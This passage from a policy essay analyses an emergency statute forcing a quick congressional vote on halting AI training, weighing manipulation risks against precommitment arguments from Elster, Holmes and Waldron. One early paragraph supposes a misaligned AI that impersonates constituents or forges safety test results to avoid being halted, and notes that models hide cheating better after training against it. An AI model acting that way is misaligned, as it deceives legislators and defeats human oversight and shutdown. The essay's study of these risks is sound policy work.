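Opponents could also repeal the statute, but they would have little reason to when a single chamber can stop the vote by itself. A majority would mainly want repeal to prevent later Congresses from reviving the procedure. The statute is therefore likely to remain law even if a chamber blocks the vote.

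### Could someone change enough minds?

These scenarios assume that someone could change members' minds. Members of Congress are probably harder to move than most people, because they have staff who check claims, positions they have already taken in public, and colleagues who will question a sudden change. But there are only 535 of them, and a manipulator could spend months on each of the few who matter. In the 220–215 House, preventing a third defection would be enough, so a method that failed with nearly every member could still succeed.

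A manipulator could also influence members through their voters. A campaign that moved votes by one percentage point would matter only in very close districts, but a ten-point shift would matter in many more if it lasted until the election.

A misaligned AI system, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, might run its own manipulation campaign. To avoid being halted, it could impersonate constituents or forge test results that made a model look safe. False evidence may be the more serious danger, because it could mislead a careful member who would resist a clever argument. False evidence could also deceive the certifying official, and then Congress would never reach a vote. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, today's misaligned models do not hide their cheating well, but training against the misbehavior that developers detect mostly makes it harder to notice.

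### What the money did in 2026

Campaign spending, an older way to influence Congress, is mostly legal and public, so it is not manipulation in itself. But it gives some idea of how easily outside money could produce a majority against a halt.

The AI industry spent heavily before the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

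The side that spent more does not seem to have got the result it wanted. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

This is mildly encouraging for supporters of the example statute, but election results are a poor measure of influence over members already in office. A representative who expects a well-funded opponent may avoid a vote on AI even if Leading the Future spends nothing in that district. The group also had more than a year to campaign, whereas lobbyists opposing a particular halt would concentrate on a few members over a few days.

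### Does a seven-day deadline help?

A short deadline seems like an advantage because it leaves less time for manipulation. If an AI company began lobbying only when the official certified an emergency, it would have a week to reach members instead of the months an ordinary bill takes.

That advantage may be small. Someone who could change a member's mind in a single conversation would not need more than a week, so the limit would mainly hinder slower methods. A developer could also begin talking to members, or misleading them, long before day zero, because it usually knows what its model can do before the government does.

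The deadline also leaves less time to discover a deception. After an AI incident affected the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company gave the first public account. The other side's account came five days later, and journalists were still reconstructing the timeline after that, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. If the official had certified an emergency on the day of the first report, members would have had two days with both accounts before the final vote, and few independent ways to check either.

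The current bills set different reporting deadlines, which would affect what members know when they vote. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, early enough for members to read the report before they vote. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, so the House might have to vote more than a week before the developer's report was due.

Manipulation could also lead a majority to pass an unwarranted halt. A competitor might fabricate evidence against a rival's training run, and frightened members could vote for the halt before anyone exposed the fraud. The ban on amendments would prevent them from narrowing the halt while they checked the evidence. The rival would lose money and time, but the halt would eventually end because the example statute provides only for a temporary one.

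Speed seems to help much more against obstruction than against manipulation. A filibuster or a slow committee works by using up time, so a deadline defeats it. But a false safety report can mislead legislators in an afternoon, and the deadline then forces a decision before anyone has checked the report.

A second vote could give members back some of that time. The example statute doesn't stop the official from certifying the same model again, so if investigators found on day 20 that a safety report was forged, a new certificate would start another seven-day process. Under a comparable rule in the FRONTIER Act, the secretary may repeat a provisional order only on materially different facts. A second vote would need the same majorities as the first, and the developer might have finished training the model by then, but members who had believed the forged report would have a chance to change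 their votes.

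## Is it legitimate to bind a majority because it may have been misled?

A two-thirds lock on the AI voting procedure, if anyone enforced it, would stop a deceived majority from cancelling the vote, but it would also stop a majority that had studied the procedure and decided it was a bad idea. Supporters of the lock therefore need to explain why the Congress that passed the law should prevail over a later one that wants to change it. The best-known explanation comes from Homer's *Odyssey*.

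### Ulysses and the mast

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him until the ship has passed the Sirens, however much he begs. This is precommitment, a step taken now to restrict one's own later choices. People do the same when they put an alarm clock across the room.

Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* why Ulysses remains his own master when he is tied to the mast. Ulysses is thinking clearly when he orders his crew to tie him up, and he knows that he will not be when he tries to take the order back. The crew also make no decisions of their own, because he has told them exactly what to do.

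Many writers have described constitutions as a way for people to bind themselves against their own later lapses in judgment. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) quotes Senator John Stockton, who in 1871 called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". The economist Friedrich Hayek compared a constitution to Peter sober binding Peter drunk.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster wrote that people bind themselves when they carry out one decision to make a later one more likely. The first decision must set off a process in the outside world. Throwing away one's cigarettes meets that condition, but merely resolving to quit does not. Elster also suggested that voters use periodic elections to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness.

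He later called that suggestion a mistake. "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind", he wrote in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), in a passage that Rothwell quotes. In the book's preface, Elster credits a criticism from the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that politicians only ever try to bind other people. Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-makers mainly bind themselves. He added that Ulysses had also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

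Seip's remark would fit a party that locked the AI procedure just before an election it expected to lose. Its members would give up little, because their opponents would be the ones wanting to cancel the vote. The Ulysses comparison works better for members who expect to stay in office and fear that lobbyists will wear them down. Symmetric entrenchment would help separate the two cases, because a party could not then impose the lock with its own votes alone.

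Elster also came to doubt that constitutions can bind at all. That doubt applies more strongly to the example statute, because clause 7 lets either chamber release itself. Levinson cites Thomas Hobbes's version of the problem, that people bound only to themselves are not bound.

### Holmes on rules that make decisions possible

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people today. As Kis summarizes Holmes's answer, a collection of individuals cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, and they cannot get far if the procedure is always open to challenge. Constitution-makers who protect a procedure from easy change therefore enable later generations to act.

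Holmes compares constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrict what people can say but also allow them to say it. He sees limits on the majority as a way to keep a democracy working. *Passions and Constraint*, St. John's review of Holmes's 1995 book of the same name, contrasts this defense of limits with the more familiar one based on individual rights.

The example statute does enable a majority in this sense, because it prevents a filibuster. But Holmes's argument shows only that a legislature needs some stable procedure. A House that cancelled the seven-day vote would have done so under a settled rule, and would still have its committees, special rules and discharge petitions. His argument seems a good reason to enact the statute but a weak reason to bind later legislatures to it.

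### Waldron's reply

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison with Ulysses. Kis, who disagrees with him, reports his objections in detail.

Waldron distinguishes precommitment, which rules out particular decisions, from choosing a procedure in advance, which leaves the decision open. By this standard, a promised vote on an AI halt is hardly a precommitment, since members may vote no. The version of the statute that starts a halt automatically is closer to one, and his objections apply more strongly to it.

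His main objection is that disagreement differs from Ulysses' loss of judgment under the Sirens' spell. When a later majority rejects an earlier one's law, only the distribution of opinion has changed. Suppose Congress enacts the seven-day procedure in 2027, and two years of false alarms then persuade most members that nobody can assess a model in a week. They have changed their minds for a good reason, and the 2027 vote is no more the country's real opinion than their later view is.

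Waldron also objects to the low opinion of voters that he finds in many arguments for binding them. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he writes that recognizing people as having rights expresses "a measure of confidence" in their moral capacities. Waluchow (2005), in *Constitutions as Living Trees*, answers that responsible people can know the limits of their own judgment and welcome review by others who are better placed. His answer is persuasive when people have asked for the review themselves, but less so when they have inherited it.

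Medical ethicists have a similar dispute about patients who give instructions in advance. According to a note by Kopeikin, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a competent patient's present choice overrides an earlier one.

Manipulation is a harder case for Waldron, because members who vote on the strength of a forged safety report have not changed their minds for good reasons. But they are not much like Ulysses either, because they are competent and sober and lack one important fact. They might switch within the hour if they learned that the report was forged, while no argument could have freed Ulysses from the spell. If members can still be told the truth in time, that seems better than binding them.

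### Who would decide that a majority had been manipulated?

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can tell without examining his state of mind, because he warned them beforehand and the island marks where the danger begins and ends. Congress would rarely have such a clear test.

A deceived majority cannot make the finding itself, because it does not know it has been deceived. The minority would have a motive to allege manipulation after every defeat. A court could weigh the evidence, but not within a week. An independent commission could act faster, but it would be overruling elected members on its own judgment, which is another of Waldron's objections. The commission would also have to interpret a vague order, whereas Ulysses's crew followed an exact one. A manipulator could also focus on winning over the commission.

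Investigators might well find proof of an attempt to mislead members, such as a forged test result, fake constituents or hidden payments, but proving that the attempt changed the outcome is much harder. In the last section's example, a deception moved 20 members and the House rejected the halt by 230 to 205. Even if investigators establish that all 20 read a forged report, the halt would have passed only if at least 13 of them voted no because of it. If eight had other sufficient reasons to vote no, the halt would still have failed, by 218 to 217. Members may not know which reason decided their vote, and embarrassed ones may say that the report made no difference.

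A member's opinion doesn't show whether they were misled. A member who thinks a model is safe may have believed a lie or may have weighed genuine evidence differently. A conclusion can be true even if it rests on a forged report. Sincerity doesn't distinguish members who were misled from those who weighed the evidence differently, since people who have been fooled usually mean what they say.

It is more useful to ask whether someone fabricated the evidence given to members or hid its source, and whether the other side had a chance to answer. Investigators can often settle those questions without deciding who is right about AI. Congress could then tell members what was false and let them vote again. If the majority holds, it seems reasonable to treat the result as genuine disagreement, although some members may stick to a public position out of pride. This test doesn't work while the deception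 remains hidden.

Kis avoids the problem in another way, by comparing procedures instead of states of mind. People who disagree about every decision may still agree that one procedure is more likely to produce good decisions. He uses this argument to defend elected legislatures against government by referendum.

Part of Kis's case concerns Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to groups choosing between two options. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Kis objects that the theorem may not apply to large electorates, because poorly informed voters can share the same distorted picture. A successful forgery could mislead a legislature in the same way. If it cut each of 101 legislators' chance of being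 right to 45%, the majority would be right only about 16% of the time.

On this approach, Congress would choose rules that make deception harder whichever side attempts it. For example, it could require members to see the evidence behind a certificate and have a second laboratory repeat the decisive test. But Kis assumes that citizens and officials are public-spirited, so he does not address deliberate manipulation. He also argues that representatives have more reason than voters to inform themselves, because each of their votes matters more. That also gives a manipulator more reason to target them.

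### When the manipulation came first

A manipulator might instead deceive the Congress that makes the commitment. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) discusses the traditional claim that people precommit when calm to prevent decisions they would make in the heat of the moment. In politics, the calm moment may not come first. Suppose a developer fakes safety results in 2027 and persuades a bare majority to require a two-thirds vote for any future halt. In 2029 the fraud is exposed and 60% of members want to stop a dangerous model, but the two-thirds requirement, if it is binding, prevents them.

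A fair vote in 2027 would not remove the objection. Waldron argues that a people can adopt an undemocratic policy democratically without making the policy itself democratic. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) reports this argument and defends precommitment against it. The fraud adds another problem, because the members who voted for the lock did not know what they were agreeing to.

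If the mistakes a lock prevents are as harmful as those it preserves, it helps on balance only when the later Congress is more likely to be deceived than the earlier one. Let *p* be the chance that the earlier Congress was deceived and *q* the chance that the later one is, and assume the two are independent. The lock prevents a mistake when only the later Congress is deceived, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)*q*. It preserves a mistake when only the earlier one was deceived, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *q*). The difference is *q* − *p*. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 30%, the lock prevents a mistake 27% of the time and preserves one 7% of the time.

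Ulysses knew that the Sirens would almost certainly mislead him. With AI, it is hard to say whether the Congress that passes the binding rule or the later Congress bound by it is more likely to be misled. During an emergency, a company with a training run at stake has a strong motive to deceive members, who have only days to check its claims. But the later Congress would know more about the actual model, and a campaign to mislead the earlier one could continue for months with few people paying attention. Making the rule hard to repeal would also increase the risk that the earlier Congress is misled, because a manipulator gains most by deceiving the Congress whose decision will last.

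The calculation leaves out the case that concerns Waldron, in which opinion has changed for good reasons and without deception. Including that case makes the lock look worse.

### Delay, renewal and an open vote

Congress could adopt three milder protections that do not require anyone to certify that a majority was manipulated. All three would probably be chamber rules, so a determined House majority could waive them too.

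According to Kis, Waldron himself suggests a waiting period. Waldron thinks mass hysteria passes quickly, so a delay could deal with it and leave majority rule intact. Clause 7 of the example statute could delay any change to the voting procedure until 30 days after a chamber adopts it. The House could still abolish the procedure, but not in time to avoid a vote due on day seven.

The delay largely meets Waldron's objection about disagreement, because a majority that still wants the change a month later gets it. In the meantime, that majority has to hold one vote, in which it can reject the halt. Delay does little if people still believe the lie after 30 days. It also does nothing about a commitment that resulted from manipulation, unless Congress delays the original statute too, which would leave it without an emergency procedure while it waits.

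Requiring renewal deals better with manipulation that happened before the commitment was made. If the procedure expired with each Congress unless both chambers held a separate vote on keeping it, a commitment obtained by fraud would not last long. Each new Congress would also choose its own restraint, which answers much of Seip's complaint about binding others. The House already readopts its statutory procedures every two years, but in a single clause that covers all of them. Posner and Vermeule quote James Madison's warning that expiring laws lead to "violent struggles" between those who want to revive them and those who want to change them. Madison was thinking of property rights, and members would probably fight less over a voting procedure when there was no emergency.

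The drawback is that a deceived majority could end the promise by doing nothing. Congress could avoid this by making the cancellation expire instead of the promise. Canada has a similar rule for laws that override certain constitutional rights. As Waluchow describes it, the legislature must acknowledge the override and renew it every five years. If a cancelled AI vote came back after 14 days unless the House cancelled it again, members would have time to learn about a forgery. The expiry of the tariff suspension in January 2026 similarly gave three Republicans their chance.

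Requiring an open vote would burden an honest majority the least. In the tariff dispute, House leaders satisfied the recorded-vote condition through votes on rules for other bills. A stricter clause would require a separate recorded vote on the cancellation. A warning could come before that vote. New Zealand's attorney-general must tell Parliament when a bill appears inconsistent with the Bill of Rights, although courts cannot strike the law down. A House officer could similarly announce that a proposed rule would cancel an emergency vote.

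If cancelling the expedited vote required a separate vote, members who had changed their minds for good reasons could say so and cancel it by simple majority. They could leave a commitment obtained by fraud just as easily. A manipulator would find it harder to persuade a wavering member, because the cancellation could not be hidden in a farm bill, and investigators could see from the record which members had switched sides. The requirement would not stop members who sincerely believed a false report, because they would cancel the expedited vote openly.

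A separate vote and a cancellation that expires after two weeks would answer most of Waldron's objections. A majority that stayed deceived for more than two weeks could still prevent the halt. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the procedure would not alter that, because the same majority could hold the vote and reject the halt.
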